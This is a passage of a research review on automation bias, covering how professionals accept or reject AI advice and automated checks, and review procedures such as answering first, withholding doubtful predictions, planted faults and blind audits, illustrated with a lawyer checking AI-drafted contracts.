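The table shows how many of the faults that a tool left unmarked people found with and without it.

| Unmarked faults | Found without the tool | Found with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers in cases with no marks (Alberdi and colleagues) | 46% | 21% |
| Unmarked cancers (Patient Care) | 37% | 30% |
| Prescribing errors (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*) | 51% | 22% |
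| Nonsense in translations (Zouhar and colleagues) | 56% | 71% |

The kind of fault probably matters more than professional skill, which can't explain the difference because the mammogram readers were professionals too. Anyone who reads "squirrels are never" can see that something is wrong, with or without a mark. A faint shadow on a mammogram leaves room for doubt, and a reader can wrongly dismiss it because the checker didn't mark it. A faulty withdrawal clause is more like the shadow, because it reads well and the lawyer will find the fault only if she compares the clause with the statute.

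The tasks also differed. The translators had to produce a complete list of errors, and every mark the program made gave them something to correct. The mammogram readers had to decide whether to recall a patient, and the students had to prescribe. For them, the absence of a warning was a reason to go ahead. A lawyer approving a contract has a task more like the readers' and students', but if her firm asked her for a list of errors, her task would be more like the translators'.

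A third difference is how informative a missing mark is. The programs in Riley's study marked only about a third as many errors as people did, so translators had good reason to keep checking unmarked text. The mammogram readers knew from the trial that CAD missed relatively few cancers. Alberdi and colleagues point out that it also marked so many harmless areas that a missing mark could be more informative than a mark. Frequent false alarms therefore don't necessarily keep reviewers alert. Gadala and colleagues cite a mammography study in which more false marks made readers miss more signs of cancer in unmarked areas.

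The translation studies show that professionals don't always defer to a program's marks. They provide little evidence about subtle faults that a usually reliable check has missed, which are the main danger for the lawyer.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, warn of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who supervise language models that judge search results blindly trust the models' labels. The risk is plausible, but the warning doesn't measure how often this happens. The two translation studies are more direct evidence because their marks came from language models, but neither gave annotators an overall verdict such as a pass.

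A study of code review would test this more directly. The maintainers in METR's study knew that the AI-written changes had passed automated tests, yet they rejected many of them, so they did not defer to the tests completely. But METR had no comparison group that reviewed the same changes without knowing the results. A better experiment would be to plant faults that the tests do not catch, show the test results to a random half of the reviewers, and compare how many faults each half finds.

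### When does deference do harm?

Even if a check makes the lawyer less careful, it may catch enough faults to make up for this. Suppose a batch of contracts contains 100 faults, and without a check the lawyer finds 70 and leaves 30. If a check catches 80 and the firm corrects them before she starts reading, at most 20 will be left, even if she finds none herself.

| Share of the other 20 that she finds | Faults left |
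|---|---|
| 70%, the same as without a check | 6 |
| 35% | 13 |
| None | 20 |

In every case, fewer faults remain than the 30 she would have left without the check. In general, let *s* be the share of all faults that the check catches, *r* the share that the reviewer finds without it, and *r′* the share of the faults missed by the check that she finds when it is running. The check increases the total number of faults left if

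(1 − s)(1 − r′) > 1 − r

In the example, this would require 0.2 × (1 − r′) to be more than 0.3, which is impossible. A check that catches at least as many faults as the unaided reviewer therefore can't increase the total number missed, even if she stops reading altogether. A weaker check can increase it. If the check catches only 50 of the 100 faults and she finds less than 40% of the other 50, more than 30 remain.

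The total doesn't show which faults remain. Suppose the 20 faults that the check missed are all of a kind it doesn't cover, such as clauses that fit the law but not the firm's plan to sell subscriptions. If the lawyer finds 70% of every kind of fault without the check, she would have left only 6 of these. If she is less careful with the check running and finds 35%, she leaves 13, and if she finds none, she leaves all 20. The check can't make up for any loss of care here because it can't detect these faults.

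In medicine, the faults that a tool catches and those it misses may affect different patients. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, argue that designers have to balance gains for some patients against harm to others. The firm has a similar problem if the faults the check doesn't cover are more serious. In the example, the lawyer working without the check leaves 24 faults that it would cover and 6 that it wouldn't. With the check, no covered faults remain, but she leaves 13 uncovered ones if she finds 35% of them. The firm is then worse off if an uncovered fault does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a covered one, even though the total has fallen from 30 to 13.

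The condition also assumes that the firm corrects every fault the check flags. If the lawyer decides which flags to act on, she may dismiss some correct ones as false alarms. Let *c* be the share of correctly flagged faults that get corrected. The condition becomes

s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − r′) > 1 − r

Suppose the check still catches 80 faults and the lawyer finds 35% of the other 20. If she dismisses more than about 21% of the correct flags, more than 30 faults remain, and the firm would have done better without the check.

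The error rates in the prescribing experiment imply that alerts would increase the number of missed errors only if they failed on more than about 59% of errors. They failed on half, and students still missed slightly fewer errors overall with alerts (43%) than without them (49%). The detection rates in Patient Care imply that CAD would reduce the number of cancers found if it left more than about 5% of cancers unmarked. The thresholds differ mainly because correct alerts prevented most prescribing errors, while correct marks on mammograms hardly changed how many cancers the doctors found.

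The counts for both conditions leave out new faults that a reviewer introduces by accepting a false alarm. The prescribing alerts look worse if the safe drugs that students left out are included.

Finally, the example assumes that an unaided lawyer would find 70% of the faults that the check misses, the same share as for all faults. The real figure may be lower if the faults that the check misses are also harder for lawyers to find. In the British trial, CAD correctly marked 82% of the cancers that were easy for readers but only 27% of the difficult ones. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* reports a similar gap for chest X-rays, where the software detected 93% of clearly visible abnormalities and 50% of obscure ones. But 12 of the 13 abnormalities that the software missed were found by at least one person.

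Suppose the lawyer would have found only 40% of the 20 faults without the check. She would have left 12, so a fall to 35% adds one missed fault instead of seven. To estimate the harm from deference, the firm therefore has to test two groups of lawyers on the same faults, all of which the check misses, and run the check for only one group. It can't use her average detection rate for this estimate.

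## Do experts accept wrong answers from AI systems?

Besides testing work, AI systems answer professional questions directly. The firm's lawyer might ask one whether a buyer can return an unwrapped filter cartridge. If the answer is wrong and she adopts it despite evidence against it, she makes a commission error.

Wrong advice can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the expert would have been right without it, so measuring how often this happens requires knowing what the expert would have answered alone. Not all of the experiments establish this, and those that do often report a rate that includes many cases where the advice could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

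### Planted errors in medical advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025 and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six made-up patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. A random half received error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

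Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Only half the cases contained errors, so the average drop in those cases was probably about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, with little difference between the groups.

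However, the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice. Suppose a physician would score 75% alone and 85% with good advice. If she recognises wrong advice and ignores it, she still scores 10 points below the comparison group, even though she hasn't accepted anything false. The trial therefore can't show how much of the difference came from deference. It also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

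*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The researchers showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Part of the drop could come from not having a correct suggestion to help them, but that probably doesn't explain a fall to 20%.

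*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another experiment, which did measure accuracy without advice. Wrong AI recommendations made its 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

### What a rate of 7% hides

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI system that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again, this time with the system's estimate on screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test.

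In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, about 7%, an expert who was right at first switched to the wrong side of 25%, where the system's estimate also was. In another 29, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The experts' estimates came closer to the true percentages on average, but slightly more of these switches were from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

The published rate of 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the system was right or the expert was wrong from the start. In those assessments, the expert could not have given up a right answer for a wrong one. If the expert was initially right and the system wrong in 200 assessments, the experts gave way in 19% of them, but if there were only 100 such assessments, they gave way in 38%.

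Some of the 38 changes may also have been unrelated to the advice. These estimates are hard to make by eye, so an expert who said 23% in the first round could easily say 27% two weeks later. A group that made both estimates without advice would have shown how often this happens.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from an AI system, and 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. That is 0.2% of all the diagnoses, but 10% of the 120 cases in which the system was wrong. That rate would be higher if it counted only the cases that the pathologists had diagnosed correctly on their own. The system still did much more good than harm, since 477 diagnoses that were wrong without it were right with it.

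An expert can also reach a wrong verdict by giving the advice only moderate weight. If *w* is the weight of the advice, then

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts gave the system's estimate a weight *w* of about 0.45, nearly as much as they gave their own. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20% and the system wrongly suggests 35%. The final estimate is 0.55 × 20 + 0.45 × 35, or about 27%, which is over the 25% line even though the expert moved less than halfway towards the advice.

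### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Immediately after recording each answer, the researchers showed the physician an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a language model well behind the best current ones, and the researchers did not insert errors into its answers.

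The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table, worked out from the published counts, shows where the gains and losses came from.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, about 3%. In six of these, CORA was also right. The other 17 were among the 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians therefore gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where wrong advice could have misled them.

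Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. They were also more likely to adopt a right answer from CORA when they saw support for it, doing so in 77% of cases compared with 34%.

The researchers did not randomly assign convincing citations to answers. A physician who already found an answer plausible may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The experiment therefore can't show that the citations caused the changes. It does show that asking reviewers to look at the sources doesn't reliably protect them from wrong answers, since these physicians had to judge the citations every time.

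### Annotators and military cadets

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, with 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. They made the first three either all correct or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven wrong. They also varied whether workers who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus.

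On the last seven tables, the workers judged roughly two thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But when spotting an error required understanding the rules for counting emissions, they caught only 31%, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. All the workers saw a suggested figure, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors they would have made without one.

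*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examines whether professional training makes people less likely to accept wrong advice. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

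In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 18.2% and 8.3%. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the model adjusted for this difference.

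Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and people became much more familiar with AI in between. The army also selects its cadets, so they may have been more careful even before their training.

### Experts who give good advice too little weight

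People also reject right answers from AI systems. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion* when it reflects a general distrust of automated advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to the language model GPT-4 in addition to conventional references. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, among the 50 participants, those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

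Distrust is only one possible reason. The physicians could use the model as they wished, so some may not have asked it for a complete diagnosis or may have asked poorly. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI help did improve physicians' scores, but the physicians still did not reliably do better than the AI system alone.

CORA's users provide clearer evidence of under-reliance because they saw its answer every time. They rejected 61 of the 171 right answers that could have corrected their own mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues also found that pathology experts were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right.

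Kahn and colleagues report that both the public and the cadets rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-reliance far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which implies about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The reported totals, 1,592 and 516, are close to these, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. If so, people who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept their answer were counted as rejecting the advice.

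*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives another reason to think that experts defer less than many experiments imply. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers or gave professionals tasks unlike their normal work. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the advice properly.

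A count of about a dozen studies with different tasks and measures is weak evidence for that explanation. Experts also know more about familiar work, so the difference could come from knowledge instead of motivation. The mammogram and dermatology studies show that specialists can defer heavily in their own field, at least in an experiment with no real patients. The lung study also tested specialists in their own field but found little harm. How often an expert accepts a wrong answer probably depends more on the error than on whether the task is familiar.

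### Why do people defer?

Checking an answer can take more time or effort than accepting it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias increases as advice becomes harder to verify. Beck's results fit this, because workers caught most errors they could see by comparing two numbers but few that required applying the rules. But applying the rules also takes more understanding, so the results don't show whether workers missed those errors because checking took more effort or because they lacked the knowledge.

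Beck and colleagues also tested whether people review figures differently when they have to correct the errors they find. Workers who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was no lower than that of the other workers (68% compared with 66%). A firm that makes its lawyer write a justification every time she rejects an AI answer, but not when she accepts one, could likewise make her less willing to reject answers, whether they are wrong or right.

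Users may stop checking a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Beck and colleagues tested whether such trust forms quickly, and found that whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no difference to how workers judged the other seven, though three examples may be too few. The ten correct ratings at the start of Dratsch's study may have built more trust, but all the radiologists saw them, so the study had no comparison group to test this.

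What people hear about a system can also affect whether they accept its answers. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs almost equally often under either description. Responding to evidence of testing is sensible, but it could mislead a lawyer if a vendor has tested its system mainly on questions unlike hers.

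Workload has a less certain effect. In the pathology study, time pressure raised the average reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, but wrong advice overturned 19 right judgements with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, chance could easily explain that difference. In the earlier experiment with drug alerts, interruptions made no detectable difference.

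There is stronger evidence that domain knowledge helps protect reviewers from wrong advice. In Dratsch's study, when the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though they were still wrong more than half the time. More experienced pathologists also moved less towards the system's estimate.

The same independence can prevent experts from benefiting from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. This doesn't prove that the specialists distrusted the suggestions, since they may have had less to learn from them. But Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts.

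In Beck's experiment, workers who liked automation accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, though only 1,230 of the workers had completed the survey on attitudes to AI. In the cadet study, a measure of trust in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so the effect of attitudes may depend on the task.

Scepticism also helped Beck's workers because more than half of the figures that counted towards their scores were wrong. Suppose a sceptical reviewer catches 80% of wrong answers but also rejects 20% of right ones, while a trusting reviewer catches 65% and rejects 10%. If four of seven answers are wrong, the sceptic decides correctly 80% of the time and the trusting reviewer 76%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic still decides correctly 80% of the time, but the trusting reviewer does so 89% of the time. A firm therefore needs to know how often its AI system is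 wrong and how much each kind of mistake costs before it chooses reviewers for their scepticism.

Accountability is the least tested of these explanations. None of these experiments compared experts who had to justify their decisions with experts who did not. People might check more carefully if they had to defend their decisions or would suffer for a mistake. Beck's bonus had no clear effect on accuracy, but it was worth only £0.75 and only one in ten workers could win it. Earning a small reward also differs from signing a contract and answering for it later.

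### When is deference rational?

Deference can be the best policy even if it sometimes produces an error. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the lawyer is right with probability *a*, the AI system is right with probability *s*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the system is

s(1 − a) ÷ [s(1 − a) + a(1 − s)]

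Suppose a lawyer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, the system does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right 68% of the time. A lawyer who knows nothing else about the question should therefore adopt the system's answer, even though she will sometimes give up a right one.

In the dermatology study, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians who always adopted its answer would have done better than the 82.6% they achieved using their own judgement. They got 31 decisions right by rejecting CORA's wrong advice, but got 61 wrong by rejecting its right advice and another 6 wrong by abandoning a right answer that they and CORA had agreed on. By this count, the physicians relied on CORA too little, although they also accepted a third of the wrong answers that could mislead them.

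The usual reply is that a system's average reliability is a poor guide to its reliability in a particular case. Suppose the system correctly answers 950 of the lawyer's 1,000 questions (95%), but only 30 of the 50 about laws that changed recently (60%). If the lawyer is still right 90% of the time on those 50, the formula gives the system only a 14% chance of being right when they disagree about one, so she should keep her own answer.

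This reply works only if the lawyer can recognise the cases in which the system is less reliable. The citations gave CORA's users a useful signal. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated it thought the citations supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But there were 75 cases in which an individual physician saw no such support and either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, and CORA was right in 50 of them. A weak citation was a good reason for physicians to look further, but not to assume that their own answer was better.

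Always deferring would also defeat the purpose of the review. If the lawyer adopts every answer, all 50 of the system's errors will reach the firm's customers. She can improve on the system's accuracy only by finding evidence about the particular question, such as the date the law changed.

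## Which review procedures keep the expert's judgement independent?

A lawyer reviewing an AI-generated contract will find evidence that the automated test's verdict is wrong only if she looks for it, and seeing a pass gives her a reason not to look. Her firm can change when she sees the verdict and what information it includes. It can also test how carefully she reads and have someone else reread some of the contracts.

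### Judging before seeing the verdict

The lawyer can read the contract and record her own judgement before she sees which clauses the automated check has marked. She then can't treat a missing mark as evidence that a clause is sound, and any disagreement with the check gives her a specific question to settle. This procedure requires her to read the whole contract without the check's help.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three *cognitive forcing* designs, which push people to think before they accept advice. In the study, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested an answer with an explanation, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the first design, participants answered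 before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

When the suggestion was wrong, participants using the forcing designs removed the suggested ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Participants with no AI system picked it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, the forcing designs did not significantly reduce how often participants followed a wrong suggestion.

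Across all the meals, the forcing designs did no better than showing the suggestion immediately, which suggests that participants also rejected more of the good suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

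People who record an answer first can still abandon it. The dermatology physicians who used CORA always recorded an answer first, yet they gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where wrong advice could mislead them. The record lets a firm count these changes, which it can't do if the lawyer sees the verdict first. Each entry has to give specifics, such as the length of the withdrawal period and the event that starts it, because a lawyer in a hurry can write "fine" beside every clause to get to the marks.

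### Withholding doubtful verdicts

A check can also withhold verdicts that are likely to be wrong and leave those questions to the expert, which is called *selective prediction*. Its designers have usually assumed, when estimating its benefit, that people who receive no verdict decide as they would without the program. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

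The clinicians made hypothetical treatment decisions using 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each has its own treatment, so every case required three decisions. A program trained on X-rays and patient records gave each cause a score from 0 to 100.

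Each clinician first treated three patients without the program, then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. For the other 134, they hid 28 of the program's 135 predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Only about 10% of the hidden predictions were correct. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that the message meant the program might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should decide for themselves.

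The table gives the results for the 28 predictions.

| Clinicians' decisions | Without the program | All predictions shown | Bad predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition that was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition that was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing bad predictions made clinicians less accurate, and hiding them recovered part of the loss. Accuracy with the predictions hidden was 55%, compared with 62% without the program, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the predictions removed the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians still missed significantly more conditions than they did without the program, but only slightly more than when they saw the bad predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless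 one.

On the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right, clinicians' accuracy rose from 76% without the program to 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% when the researchers hid the bad ones. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without the program, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones hidden, so by this measure withholding did more good than harm.

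The evidence that clinicians missed more cases when the program withheld its prediction is weaker for diagnoses, the main outcome the researchers had named in advance. Clinicians missed 46% of the conditions when the prediction was withheld and 39% without the program, a difference that chance could explain. Withholding the prediction brought diagnostic accuracy back up from 53% to 62%, close to the 63% clinicians achieved without the program.

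Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the program had found nothing, and others may have thought more about the causes that still had scores. Among clinicians who had never used such tools, the share of treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher when the program withheld its prediction than when they worked without the program. Among those who had used them, it was 2 points higher. Experience with the tools may help people interpret the message, but the clinicians who had it were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

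The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real program has to estimate which of its predictions are doubtful, so it will show some wrong ones and hide some right ones. The gain in accuracy is therefore probably close to the best a firm could expect from this method.

If the contract check passes nine clauses but gives no verdict on the tenth, which concerns returns of unwrapped filters, the lawyer may read the blank as a weak pass. The firm could set the software to block her approval until she has answered the question about that clause herself. This should make the blank harder to overlook, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a rule.

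### Listing what the checks did not cover

The same misunderstanding can arise with faults that no check looks for. A notice could tell the lawyer, for example, that no program compared the contract with the firm's plan to sell subscriptions. A general warning that automated checks can make mistakes probably won't help much. The students who prescribed with drug alerts had such a warning and still missed most of the errors that the system failed to flag.

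Skitka compared several warnings in a second flight experiment, with 144 students. She told some students that they could check the automated aid's instructions against their gauges, and others that they had to. She taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

Neither the order to verify nor the word on the screen had any detectable effect. Teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but did not reduce omission errors. One plausible reason is that people can check a wrong instruction but have no cue for where to look when one is missing.

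A list of specific gaps shows the lawyer where to look, so it may help more than a general warning. But if it names only subscriptions and the return address, she may read everything else less carefully, so she should get it after her first reading. No experiment described here tested such a list, and it can include only gaps that somebody has noticed.

### Evidence the lawyer can verify quickly

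A check can explain its verdict, but participants in Buçinca's experiment who saw an explanation immediately still followed most of the wrong suggestions. A Tech Policy Press commentary, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that explanations help mainly when engaging with them is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to scrutinise the result.

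For the contract, this favours showing the lawyer evidence rather than an argument. A paragraph defending the withdrawal clause takes effort to assess, and a language model can write an equally fluent one for an unlawful clause. If the program displays the clause beside the exact words of the law, the lawyer can see in seconds that the clause has "order" where the law has "physical possession". An ordinary program should copy both passages from their sources, so that a language model can't misquote them.

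Evidence that is quick to check can still mislead if it covers only part of the question. The lawyer may confirm that the period starts on delivery but not ask whether "delivery" means the first parcel or the last. The program should therefore show the whole provision, including its exceptions, even though it takes longer to read.

### Planted faults

None of these procedures lets the firm check whether the lawyer is still reading carefully. Airports check their security screeners' attention with *threat image projection*, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. The system records whether the screener notices and then gives feedback. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

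*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examines a European airport where screeners detected 88% of the inserted threat images. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 images. After correcting for the number of missed images in the sample, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. The 88% may therefore overstate how well screeners would find a real weapon that someone had tried to hide.

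Planted targets can also improve detection. People miss a target more often when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce this effect in students who searched for letters on a screen. In the first experiment, only one display in ten contained the target. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms.

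The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In the second experiment, 160 students searched for both T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at items resembling the letter the researchers planted most often. They still looked at about as many items as before.

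If a firm tests its lawyer by planting only wrong dates, the lawyer may learn to look for dates. The firm should use realistic faults of several kinds, particularly ones that earlier checks missed, and plant them in copies so that nobody can publish them by accident. Dietz and colleagues propose a similar test for people who review labels from language models, with rewards for finding the false ones, but they present it as an untested safeguard to try.

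A few planted faults give only a rough measure of how well a reviewer detects them. If the lawyer finds 16 of 20, her true detection rate for such faults could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The firm could use this result to decide whether to examine her reviewing more closely, but not to rank her against a colleague who found 17.

### A blind audit of contracts that passed

Planted faults show what the lawyer misses among faults that the firm already knows about. To find unknown ones, the firm still needs the random audit of passed contracts, and the auditor should not see the verdicts or the first reviewer's notes. If a share *f* of the passed contracts are faulty and the auditor detects a share *d* of the faulty ones she reads, the probability that she finds at least one in a sample of *n* is

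1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

Suppose 2% of the passed contracts are faulty and the auditor reads 150. If she detects every faulty contract she reads, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. If she detects only 70% of them, each contract has a 1.4% chance of producing a finding, and her chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − 0.986¹⁵⁰, or about 88%. She would have to read 213 contracts to raise it back to 95%.

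The auditor's detection rate also affects how much assurance a clean audit gives. If she finds no faults in 150 passed contracts, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of the passed contracts are faulty, provided she misses nothing. If she detects only 70% of faulty contracts, that limit rises to about 2.8%.

But the 70% is an average, and there may be a kind of fault that she never detects. A larger sample makes up for faults that she overlooks by chance, but not for gaps in her knowledge. If she doesn't know that the law now requires a withdrawal button, for example, reading 213 contracts instead of 150 won't help her notice that it is missing.

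Finding a fault is also easier than measuring the fault rate. If the auditor finds three faulty contracts in 150, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.7%, even if she misses nothing. The firm would know that the check lets some faults through, but not whether the rate is above the 4.8% at which it should review every passed contract.

An auditor who receives only passed contracts can infer that the check passed them all. She would also be looking for about three faulty contracts in 150, and Becker and colleagues cite evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The firm can reduce both problems by mixing flagged contracts into the sample and removing the labels. If 80 of 125 flagged contracts and 3 of 150 passed ones are faulty, about 30% of the mixed pile is faulty. However, the experiment with letters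 suggests that the auditor may then concentrate on the kinds of fault that the check already flags.

### A second reader

A second lawyer can catch faults the first one missed, provided she doesn't simply follow her colleague. In Skitka's experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. But both members of a pair watched the same automated aid, and one also had sums to do. A second person at the same screen may therefore not help, but the experiment didn't test having someone review the work separately.

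People may also make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as people working alone. The firm should therefore not tell the first lawyer which contracts a colleague will read again. The evidence on separate readings is mixed. Becker and colleagues report that one study found that having two people search made them less likely to miss rare targets, while another did not.

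If the two lawyers work independently, the overlap between their findings also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose each finds 14 faults in the same contracts, with 10 in common. The second lawyer found 10 of the first one's 14, or 71%, so her own 14 are probably about 71% of the total. That puts the total at about 20 (14 ÷ 0.71). Together they found 18, so about two remain, and probably more if both tend to overlook the same kinds of fault. The estimate is invalid if the second lawyer sees the first one's notes, because the overlap no longer shows what she would have found herself.

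### Making the reviewer accountable

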